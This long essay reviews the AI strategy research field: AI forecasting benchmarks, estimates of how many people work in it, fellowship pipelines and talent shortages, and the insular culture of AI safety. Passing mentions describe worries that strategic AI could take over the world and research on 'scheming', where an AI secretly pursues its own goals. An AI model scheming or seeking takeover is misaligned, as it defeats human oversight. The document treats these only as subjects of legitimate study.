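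Most measurements so far come from neighbouring subjects. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 article about business strategy, concludes that current models can rival experienced professionals at producing plausible strategic narratives and options, especially for start-ups. An experiment described in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* went further than plausibility and compared AI predictions with human ones. Csaszar, one of the researchers, cautioned that the setting was narrow and that strategic foresight has no recognised champion for AI to beat, as chess had in Garry Kasparov.

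Even forecasting ability is difficult to measure well. According to *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, existing benchmarks rank AI forecasters without explaining why some do better. Most use live questions, which researchers cannot repeat under the same conditions because the world keeps changing. Researchers can instead ask about past events that happened after a model's training data ends, and let the model search only old web pages. But Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to use later knowledge when it answered questions set as of October 2025. None of this work tests a question like whether China would sabotage an American AI project.

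One of Gooen's readers worried instead that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI needs before it can take over the world, and so preferred more passive systems that check knowledge the way academics do. Gooen expected strategic ability to improve gradually and to bring only limited gains at first. He recommended starting with systems about twice as good as the best human intellectuals, giving them little power to act, and using their advice to decide what to do next.

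He also expected trust to grow slowly. If transformative AI were five years away, he thought building capable AI intellectuals and getting institutions to trust them might take three of those years. He thought many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and that decision-makers often ignore people who recommend the right course. They may also ignore an AI that gives the same advice. Waiting for AI is therefore safer when researchers will use the answer themselves than when they have to persuade a government to accept it.

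## How many people work on it

Published figures for the size of the field range from fewer than 20 people to about 500, mostly because they cover different groups. The smallest figure includes only people who work full time on the biggest questions. The largest includes civil servants, campaigners and academics, many of whom have never had to decide which goals humanity should pursue with advanced AI.

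### What each figure counts

The figure of fewer than 20, which AI Safety Fundamentals took from an unnamed expert, covers only full-time strategy staff "employed by all multi-person organizations combined", so it excludes independent researchers and anyone who combined strategy with other work. AI Safety Fundamentals did not explain how the expert arrived at it. The same page quotes Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* without naming him, but the figure isn't in that post, so there is no good reason to attribute it to him. The page is undated but describes organisations' plans for 2022, so the figure is probably one insider's impression from about that time.

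In January 2022, Clarke guessed in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that around 60 people worked in AI governance because they were concerned about AI's very long-term effects. This estimate covers more than strategy research, since it includes people who draft policies, argue for them and put them into practice. But it counts only people with that motive, so it leaves out most of CSET's staff. Clarke listed the organisations where these people worked, but not how many worked at each.

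The figure of about 500 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that AI safety has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. The non-technical count includes policy, governance and advocacy as well as research, so strategy researchers are only part of it. His earlier paper, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), put the numbers at around 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers.

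The newest figure for strategy itself is from April 2026, when 80,000 Hours wrote that there were "probably only dozens" of people doing dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI. A footnote to that sentence cites a 2024 research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute. The agenda supports the sentence's other claim, that there are many important questions to cover, but it doesn't count researchers. The estimate also leaves out people who do macrostrategy only as a sideline, since it covers only "dedicated" research.

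80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, across all kinds of work. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at AI companies and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Neither figure shows how many people work on strategy. McAleese's 2025 count is older but more useful for estimating the size of the field, because it lists each organisation separately.

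### McAleese's method and its faults

McAleese found organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then looked at each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn profile and publications. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. He described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess based on all this.

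Because McAleese published his list, readers could check the entries they knew about. The table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, at 25 FTEs. A member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI, which would reduce the figure to about 6. The same person expected the table to overcount other broad institutions too, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which it lists at 15. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated some of them.

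Another reader, who works on technical AI safety at a university, thought the total was probably too low. The method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and much of the work happens elsewhere. The reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "responsible AI" centres in the United States. McAleese accepted this point too. The coverage of companies also has gaps, since the non-technical table includes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but nobody at Anthropic.

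Other objections concerned his estimates for past years. McAleese assumed that every organisation had been its present size since the year it started. His table lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which began in 2010, so his chart shows 30 there in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought his figure of about 50 technical researchers for that year was too high and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and blamed the assumption, which also affects the non-technical chart. It does not change the total for 2025, but it makes the growth rates unreliable.

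Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that year was above 100. The reader suggested that if McAleese kept discovering people who had worked in the field for years, the current count might also be too low, by 50–100%. McAleese thought the old figures had risen partly because he had found more organisations and partly because the new assumption had replaced his 2022 one, that organisations grew steadily from their founding.

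In the LessWrong edition of the 2025 count, the text and table also disagree. The text gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table has 45 and 489. The text of the Effective Altruism Forum edition matches the table. Readers there had named missing organisations and McAleese had promised to add them, so he may have updated the LessWrong text but not the table. The difference is small, but only the figure of 489 FTEs can be checked.

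### A recount of the table

McAleese gave each organisation a label, and the entries add up as follows:

| Label | Organisations | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50), GovAI (40), UK AI Security Institute (25) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre (25), CSET (20), AI Objectives Institute (16) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
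| Forecasting, whistleblower support and watchdog | 3 | 26 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Total | 45 | 489 | |

The sums are correct, but the labels don't show who does strategy research. GovAI is labelled governance, although Clarke names it as a place where people do both strategy and tactics research. The AI Futures Project, which tries to forecast how AI will develop, is labelled advocacy. Epoch AI has its own label, though most definitions of the field would include at least some of its forecasting. On the other hand, the 161 FTEs labelled research include all 25 at the Leverhulme Centre.

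The total also includes 85 FTEs, about a sixth of the table, at three government bodies: the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European AI Office helps to apply the EU's AI law, which counts as implementation on Clarke's spectrum. Some officials at the three bodies may work on strategic questions, but this is not their organisations' purpose.

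A better starting point is the organisations that people in the field say do strategy research. Eight of those on Clarke's list are in the table: GovAI, CSET, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Rethink Priorities, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Together they have 108 FTEs. The 80,000 Hours list of macrostrategy employers adds Forethought, the AI Futures Project and the Future of Life Institute, which have 23 more. AI Impacts and Epoch AI, which do forecasting, add another 23, for a total of 154.

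Clarke says only that "some people" at the listed organisations do strategy research. If the share is between a third and two thirds, which is a guess, these organisations have roughly 50 to 100 FTEs of strategy research. This estimate leaves out independent researchers, academics, Anthropic's staff, and people at technical organisations such as Redwood Research who sometimes write about strategy. Even so, 500 is probably five to ten times too high as a count of strategy researchers.

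A stricter definition gives a smaller number. Forethought, the AI Futures Project, the Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts have 21 full-time-equivalent staff between them. Adding the people who do mainly macrostrategy at larger organisations would bring the total to a few dozen, which fits the 80,000 Hours figure.

### How fast the number has grown

McAleese says his model shows the non-technical field growing about 30% a year. But his rounded totals rise from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, which is growth of about 71% a year. At 30% the field would double in a little over two and a half years, and at 71% in less than a year and a half.

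The 71% growth rate depends on a weak estimate for 2022. The "100" was a total of 86, rounded up, and McAleese gave it a range of 41 to 203. He also said he put less work into it than into the technical count. One commenter went through an earlier version of the list and argued for about 55, partly because CSET and the Leverhulme Centre had few people focused on AI safety. McAleese then lowered several of his estimates. Given McAleese's range for 2022, growth to 489 could have been anywhere between 34% and 128% a year.

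The two counts also cover different organisations. The 2022 count named 12 non-technical organisations and added 10 researchers elsewhere. Comparing it with the 2025 table shows where the extra people came from:

| Group of organisations | Number of organisations | FTEs in 2022 count | FTEs in 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in both counts | 12 | 76 | 166 |
| Already existed in 2022, but not named in that count | 13 | – | 128 |
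| Started after 2022 | 20 | – | 195 |
| Researchers elsewhere | – | 10 | – |
| Total | 45 | 86 | 489 |

The 128 FTEs in the second row are at organisations such as the AI Now Institute (founded in 2017) and The Future Society (2014), so not all of them joined the field after 2022. McAleese was mostly counting more kinds of organisation than before, and the 71% growth figure includes the effect of that change.

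The 12 organisations in both counts, which allow a fairer comparison, grew from 76 FTEs to 166, or about 30% a year. Some of that increase may also come from broader counting, since the Leverhulme Centre alone went from 4 to 25. Using 6 as the Centre's 2025 figure lowers the growth rate for the 12 to about 25% a year.

This comparison leaves out new organisations, so it probably understates the overall growth of non-technical AI safety. If the 13 organisations missing from the 2022 count had also grown 30% a year, they would have had about 59 FTEs in 2022. Adding the 76 at the 12 named organisations gives 135, and growth from 135 to 489 is about 54% a year. Much of this growth was in governments, which set up the three bodies mentioned above in 2023 and 2024.

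McAleese's model also gives about 30%, but this is weak support for the figure. He says a linear model fits the non-technical data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage growth rate falls over time, and the 30% seems to be an average over the whole period. If organisations never change size, as he assumes, the founding dates in the table give 10 FTEs in 2010 and 489 in 2025, an average of 30% a year. All 10 FTEs in 2010 are at DeepMind, which had only just started and is unlikely to have had a governance team of ten.

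The same series gives a very different rate for recent years, with growth of only 18% a year from 294 FTEs in 2022 to 489 in 2025. This makes recent growth look too slow, because the series counts every organisation that existed in 2022 at its full 2025 staff. The comparison of totals makes recent growth look too fast because of the wider list.

For strategy research, 30% is the safer figure, mainly because the 12 organisations grew at about that rate, but it may still be too high. The seven labelled "research" doubled from 38 FTEs to 76, or 26% a year. With the lower figure for the Leverhulme Centre, they grew by only 14% a year. Adding GovAI, which grew from 10 to 40, brings this back up to 26%, so a single organisation can nearly double the apparent growth rate.

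An earlier forecast also suggests that the wider list explains much of the jump. In March 2024, in a reply on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese applied 28% annual growth to his 2022 total of 400 and got about 580. He had originally estimated that rate for technical researchers only. Three years of growth at that rate would have meant about 630 technical and 210 non-technical workers in 2025. His new count had about 600 and 500, so the technical number was close to the forecast and the non-technical number was more than twice the forecast.

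Academic work may have grown faster than any of these rates. McAleese suspected this in 2024, and his counts of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" support the idea. They rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, or almost 90% a year. But researchers choose their own tags, so the counts may include people who don't work on AI strategy, such as lawyers who study facial recognition.

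## How people enter the field and why many cannot

People usually enter AI strategy research through a fellowship, a paid placement of about three months in which a newcomer works on a project with an experienced supervisor. Thousands of people apply for these places every year, and the few organisations that employ strategy researchers have little permanent work to offer fellows afterwards.

### From a first course to a research post

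80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers first read widely, spend 10 or 20 hours on one research question, publish what they write on a blog or forum, and ask researchers for comments. It also recommends AGI Strategy, a course from BlueDot Impact. Most of this is open to anyone, and it gives newcomers written work to show when they apply to more selective programmes.

Fellowships differ in how much freedom they offer. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* gives fellows two weeks to explore AI policy before they settle on their own research proposal with a supervisor's advice. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* usually places fellows in a supervisor's existing work and takes only a few independent projects. It pays $18,000, or $24,000 to senior fellows, and has a research track and an applied track. Fellows on the applied track might run a policy workshop or help assess grant applications.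 The programme closest to strategy research is the stream that MATS runs with Forethought. MATS lists three mentors for it, and each participant meets one of them weekly.

| Programme | Applications | Places | What participants did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI three-month fellowship, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later |
| GovAI Research Scholars (one year), 2025 | Not given | 15 | Some stay at GovAI, others move to government or companies |
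| IAPS fellowship, spring 2027 | Not given | Up to 45 | Employers named, but no percentage |
| MATS, all subjects, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 offers | 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety |
| BlueDot courses | Not given | Not given | 25% get "impactful roles" within six months |

The GovAI figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If all 18,000 applications were for the fellowship, about one in 220 succeeded. The odds were slightly worse in 2024, when there were 9,700 applications and, judging by the growth GovAI reports, 36 fellows. A note by GovAI's director in the same report gives the number of participants in 2025 as 74, not 81, which barely changes the odds. MATS's (2026) analysis of its own selection process implies that about one applicant in 18 received an offer, but only some of those offers were for strategy because Policy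 & Strategy was one of five tracks.

The employment figures aren't comparable. GovAI counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance, so an alumnus who moved into technical AI safety isn't counted in its 60%. BlueDot's 25% is hard to interpret. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, reports that BlueDot doesn't define what counts as an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers.

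After a fellowship, a promising researcher might spend a year at GovAI as a Research Scholar. In 2025 GovAI offered three former Scholars more permanent posts as Research Fellows. According to Fundit's *GOVAI Research Fellows*, a copy of a 2026 job notice, these posts have renewable two-year contracts and are for people who have already shown that they can produce influential research. Other Scholars moved to the UK AI Security Institute or Microsoft. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, an alumna named Claire held a fellowship at ERA, another training programme, later became a Research Scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Training programmes therefore supply staff to companies and governments as well as research groups, and a successful alumnus may not return to strategy research.

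Some people do more than one fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 alumni of nine programmes, including 118 from GovAI and 12 from IAPS, and found that 72 (11%) did another fellowship afterwards. They may have failed to find a job or, as one commenter suggested, they may simply have needed six months to change careers. Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, but he had no formal definition of such work and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

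### Too few able people, or too few places for them?

Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* described two shortages that people still confuse. The field had too few people who could untangle its questions, and its organisations had too little capacity to take on new researchers and use them well.

A shortage of good applicants and a shortage of posts need different remedies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field's organisations can employ and supervise ten new researchers. If only four applicants are good enough, training six more people to that standard will fill the empty posts. If thirty are good enough, training six more will only raise the number left without a post from 20 to 26. Funders would then do more good by paying for new posts and supervisors.

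A low acceptance rate fits either story. GovAI's 18,000 applications could include a hundred people capable of good research or several thousand. The following evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | If able people are scarce | If places are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Funded places | Some stay empty | Nearly all fill |
| An employer's second choice for a job | Much weaker than the first | About as good |
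| People who narrowly miss a fellowship | Do weaker work if they get a chance elsewhere | Do equally good work if they get a chance, but many never do |
| New money for research posts | Organisations struggle to fill the posts | Organisations fill them without lowering their standards |

Very little of this evidence is public. The audit examined 17 training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot but not GovAI or IAPS. None had published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected, although the programmes score applicants and keep their contact details. The author, a specialist in evaluation who is new to AI safety, proposes comparing people who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. Since the two groups should have been about equally able when they applied, a large difference in how many work full time on AI safety 18 months later would probably be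 due to the programme. Most cohorts are too small for this comparison, so programmes would have to pool their data.

This comparison could show that a fellowship helped its fellows, but not that it added anyone to the field, because a fellow might take a job that an equally good person would otherwise have had. As the audit's author points out, only employers can say whether that happened. The closest evidence the author found was a report by 80,000 Hours that employers had not otherwise been considering the candidates in 15 of its headhunting placements.

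The audit also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that people this motivated might have entered the field anyway. A commenter from MATS replied that its main aim is to get strong people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible. Speed helps when there are vacancies to fill, but much less if fellows are only taking posts from one another.

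### What the review of talent shortages found

The broadest recent account is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026). In April 2026 Weronika Żurek collected all the posts and documents she could find from about the past three years on hiring and training in AI safety. She added five interviews with senior operations staff and informal conversations with people in other roles. She had been in the field for only four months, and she warns that much of her material comes from a few prolific sources, especially MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

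Żurek reports acceptance rates below 3% at many fellowships, based on her unpublished research. She gives this figure when discussing technical roles, so it isn't an estimate for strategy or governance programmes. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She also counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships connected with the AI existential risk community, and guesses that they produce several hundred alumni a year.

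Most of the governance fellowships had plenty of applicants, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. According to the first row of the table, this suggests a shortage of able people. It could also mean that selectors set the bar too high or failed to recognise good candidates, and Żurek thinks the programmes may be losing many people who could meet the bar. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* takes the opposite view of the jobs market, calling it an "employment marketplace failure" when people with the right skills cannot find a role.

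Both complaints can be true because the shortages affect people at different stages. Żurek finds a good supply of junior technical researchers but a lack of senior ones to supervise them. Organisations without enough supervisors hire only juniors who can already work independently, and turn away people who would be good after a year of guidance. More introductory courses won't do much to create places for these people, at least until some of the courses' graduates have become supervisors.

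It is less clear how far this applies to governance and strategy. Żurek found almost no public information on what governance organisations need. In a 2023 survey she cites, they said they wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda. Newer, unpublished data suggest that they want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, a law degree or a home near Washington or Brussels, so an employer can have hundreds of applicants but be legally or practically able to hire very few of them.

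GovAI plans to host about 100 fellows in 2026 but to add only four to nine people to its 17-person research team, an increase of 25–50%, so most fellows will have to find work elsewhere. GovAI's 60% figure suggests that many of them do, but since other employers' vacancies are mostly unknown, nobody can say how many more fellows the field could employ.

### Why it is hard to pick the right people

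Flynn thought that past success was the only way to tell who could do disentanglement research. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* gives Nick Bostrom as his example of someone good at it, but that example does little to help recruiters compare recent graduates. Judging people by past success also favours those who already had the time and support to produce something.

According to 80,000 Hours, macrostrategy researchers need a doctorate only for academic posts, and other employers often care more about skills than credentials. This opens the field to people with unusual careers, but recruiters then have to judge qualities such as research taste (the ability to notice which questions matter).

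Early judgements of promise are often wrong about individuals. The audit cites a senior researcher's assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which compared early and later ratings of their promise on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, someone first rated half a point below a cut-off would have had more than a one-in-three chance of ending up above it. The two people who did best were initially judged "somewhat above average" and "below average".

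Large numbers of applications make careful judgement harder. Żurek says reviewers have very little time for each one, though most people who run these programmes doubt that AI can review CVs well. MATS still used a language model in summer 2026 to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then grade the rest against written criteria. Mentors ranked the people who applied to work with them. On the empirical research track, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS gives no such formula for its Policy & Strategy track, which has no obvious equivalent of a programming score.

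IAPS assesses applicants with a written task, a short recorded interview and a live interview, and says it mainly looks for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. A written task gives a better indication than a CV of how someone handles an unfamiliar question, but the people best able to mark it are the senior researchers who are also needed as supervisors.

Forethought's *Careers* describes what one employer looks for in researchers. Forethought has no house views and is keen for researchers to develop and pursue their own agendas, including by finding out where its existing work is wrong, as long as they focus on helping the world through the transition to superintelligence. Its staff have backgrounds in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics, and it would like to hire technical people who think about what future AI models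 might look like. For its MATS stream, it wants people who write and think clearly, have good taste in research directions, reason well and are fairly independent, and research experience is only a bonus.

Researchers need to be independent partly because, as 80,000 Hours warns, they won't always have someone more experienced to ask about questions that hardly anyone has studied. Selecting for independence lets a small organisation hire people it has little time to train, but it also excludes people who would become independent with more help. The only help those people get may be a weekly meeting during a three-month fellowship.

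### Growing the field or borrowing from others

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke describes two models of field-building. In the growth model, the field recruits many people who share its aims and trains them to do the important research and policy work. In the metropolis model, which Clarke credits to Dafoe, the field builds close ties with existing communities, such as policymakers, social scientists and machine learning researchers, and draws on their expertise.

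Under the growth model, a specialist in checking compliance with arms-control treaties, for example, would do a fellowship, leave her profession and compete for a post at an AI governance organisation. Under the metropolis model, she would keep her job and spend some of her time on how governments could verify a limit on AI training. This needs no new post, so it avoids much of the shortage of places. But somebody has to define a question she can study without first adopting the field's outlook, and convince her that it deserves her time. Muehlhauser found it difficult to define such questions.

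Clarke thought the growth model might be most useful once the field was less held back by a lack of strategic clarity. If the field doesn't yet know which goals to pursue, it has less use for hundreds of people trained to pursue them. The metropolis model can't replace that clarity either, although outside experts can answer some of the questions that clarity depends on.

Current programmes combine the two. GovAI lends some of its Research Scholars to the British government and the OECD, and planned a part-time course for US congressional and executive staff in autumn 2026. IAPS says it started with twelve fellows in 2024. Its later fellows include Yvette Bourcicot, who had spent more than twenty years in national security and technology policy and held a senior civilian post in the US Army.

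Both models can still produce the wrong mix of people. Żurek argues that the field trains too few generalists compared with researchers, even though operations posts are among the hardest to fill. One good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. GovAI, for example, expanded its operations team in 2025 and expects the larger team to let it add up to 30 staff over the coming years and support more than 100 fellows. Grantmakers, who fund new posts, are also scarce. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job in AI safety.

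Training organisations have begun to respond. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says some of the most sought-after people are operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers. GovAI's applied track admits people with experience in such work, and IAPS has a track with a similar purpose. Even at Forethought, the only opening with an application deadline in August 2026 was in operations, though it was also inviting expressions of interest from researchers.

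Żurek says many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants but almost none who meet the employer's expectations. For senior operations posts, organisations tend to find either young people who share their aims or experienced people who don't. Whether that is a shortage depends on how much knowledge of AI safety the job really requires. Żurek thinks finance and legal staff can come from outside the field, while programme managers usually need to know it well.

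Żurek also wrote that there were almost no pools of people outside AI safety with experience of building a field. One commenter found this astounding, because environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and labour, religious and health movements have decades of such experience and employ tens of thousands of people in this kind of work. Żurek answered that these people exist but that an employer has no obvious place to look for them. This is a recruitment problem, and advertising to those movements would be a cheap way to find out how large it is.

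## How a small, close-knit community affects its research

An epistemic community is a network of experts, often from several professions. In the usual definition, by the political scientist Peter Haas, its members have the same values, view of what causes a problem, and tests for whether a claim is sound, and they work on the problem in similar ways. Even a small epistemic community can influence governments, but it loses authority if its members stop agreeing.

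AI strategy research only partly fits this definition. Many of its early researchers shared longtermist values, but Muehlhauser found that experienced people in the field disagree about what makes a catastrophe more likely. The field also lacks settled methods, so it has few common tests for whether a claim is sound. Its members mostly share a sense of which problems matter.

### Shared ideas and how they spread

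In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) apply the term to AI safety as a whole, which overlaps heavily with strategy research. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk now form one epistemic community. To find out what sustains it, they examined web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

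Ahmed and colleagues think that the community's recruitment and research strengthen each other, and that members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of AI and gets ideas, career advice and research from the same community. The student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the community's forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. Later, while working at a company that builds language models, the former student still spends evenings reading papers posted on those forums.

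People can also take part without sharing the community's beliefs. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund, a large effective altruist funder, to get a semester free of teaching. They thought of it as an ordinary grant. Other people wore effective altruist merchandise but told Ahmed they just liked the community and didn't agree with all its ideas. The "clearly-defined shared values" that Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the community may therefore be held mainly by its core members.

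A study of how beliefs spread cannot show whether they are true, so a group that recruits through forums and prizes may still be right about AI. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their work doesn't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Students in most disciplines read the same books, take career advice from their teachers and compete for prizes. A comparison would need to look at the same activities in another field, such as AI ethics or climate science.

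The study's own peer review had a similar weakness. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. The editors chose this method because earlier reviewers had found such work too negative about the AI community or too quick to generalise. Sympathetic reviewers can improve an argument, but they are less likely to question assumptions they share with its author.

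Critics have the same worry about AI safety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes researchers who study "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They fear that colleagues could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago, because people already concerned about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Strategy research leaves even more room for this bias, since its historical evidence is often ambiguous.

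Shared assumptions do have advantages, especially early on. In *aog's Shortform*, a forum writer argues that a group with a common framework can develop ideas that would seem strange to outsiders, which makes new discoveries more likely. Someone who wants to know whether China would sabotage an American superintelligence project can get useful comments from such a group without first persuading everyone that superintelligence is possible. The drawback is that the group may never examine that assumption.

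The community also has factions with different priorities. aog describes one cluster around MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group Pause AI, whose members think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. Another, around Redwood Research, the testing organisation METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, found more opposition to standard views, such as the view that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat, than its interviewers expected. This may be because they asked people to give their own views and not defer to others. All 17 interviewees were AI safety experts, so they probably didn't include anyone who thinks the whole subject is a mistake.

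Shared values affect what work people choose as well as what they believe. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that people in the field get more credit for individual research than for building organisations and coordinating people, partly because many of the movement's founders were academics or individual contributors at technology companies. If so, this may be one reason the field has more would-be researchers than places to employ them.

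### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured how far AI safety researchers are separated from AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms such as unfair treatment by algorithms. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as "pure safety", those that matched only ethics keywords as "pure ethics", and the rest as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

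They then mapped who had written papers with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. With two groups of these sizes, random pairing would give about 50%.

This percentage seems to leave out everyone with a mixed label, who made up 51% of the authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. Those figures imply about 2.8 safety-safety and 2.1 ethics-ethics collaborations for each one between the two sides. If mixed authors are left out, that makes 4.9 out of 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1%, within one side. The division is therefore real among people who stick to one subject, but half the authors in the network had touched on both. However, a single paper with keywords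 from both lists is enough to get a mixed label.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting the two sides. To see what chance would produce, they kept the network the same and shuffled the labels.

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
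| Safety-ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But most of that concentration remains when the labels are random, so it arises mainly because some researchers have a great many co-authors. The last row is better evidence that the fields are divided.

The makeup of the safety side of the division is less clear. *Whose Safety?* (2026) checked the labels on 4,317 of the papers against a narrower definition. It agreed with 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. Most of the papers whose safety label it rejected were about making AI reliable in general or about ordinary machine learning. The broader definition is legitimate, but under it much of the measured distance is between AI ethics and technical machine learning.

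Both sides have reasons to keep their distance. Critics of AI safety say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Engineers reply that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model. Still, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analysed 3,555 papers, found that both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because citations are a noisy measure of influence. But researchers can read one another's work without writing papers together, so their results cannot show how far ideas spread between the fields.

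In a second study, *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) used 101,919 technical AI papers posted on the preprint repository arXiv between 2014 and 2024 to look at academic disciplines. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a program to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems.

Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, wrote most about society. On average, 20.9% of the sentences examined in their papers were about society, compared with 7.8% for teams made up entirely of computer scientists. But from 2014 to 2024, the computer-science-only teams' share of all such sentences rose from 49.0% to 71.2%, while the first group's share fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The proportion of papers written by computer-science-only teams hardly changed,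 so it doesn't explain their growing share of these sentences.

This may be good news, if computer scientists have started to take social questions more seriously. Markus and colleagues also suggest that their method counts some computational social scientists as computer scientists. The sample contains very little AI strategy research and leaves out law reviews and political science journals. Still, it suggests that strategy researchers who need to know how ministries or armies behave will find less and less of that expertise among people who write technical AI papers, and will have to look for it elsewhere, as Dafoe recommends in his metropolis model.

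### Work that outsiders cannot read

Nobody seems to have counted how much AI strategy research stays unpublished, but private documents appear often in the field's history. Flynn quoted a draft by Dafoe, for example, and Rethink Priorities at first shared the results of a survey only on request. Much other work is public but has never gone through academic review, because its authors posted it on a forum or their organisation's website.

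Some secrecy is sensible. A detailed study of how to disable a data centre would help anyone who wanted to attack one, and government officials may speak more openly to a researcher who won't publish the conversation. Often, though, researchers don't publish because they lack time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very long at the frontier of AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said non-academic researchers had told him they avoided conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

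Company staff may need permission to publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal teams checking papers for anything unflattering. According to the employee, most of their comments were about appearances rather than accuracy, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one person's account of one company, but it describes a bias that readers couldn't detect from the published papers.

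Unpublished work hurts newcomers most. They cannot see which approaches have failed, so they may spend months repeating one. They may also misjudge what experienced researchers believe if the current version of an argument is in a document they have never heard of. Critics can only answer the public version, and may then hear that a private one is stronger. When failures go unpublished, it is also hard to judge the field as a whole.

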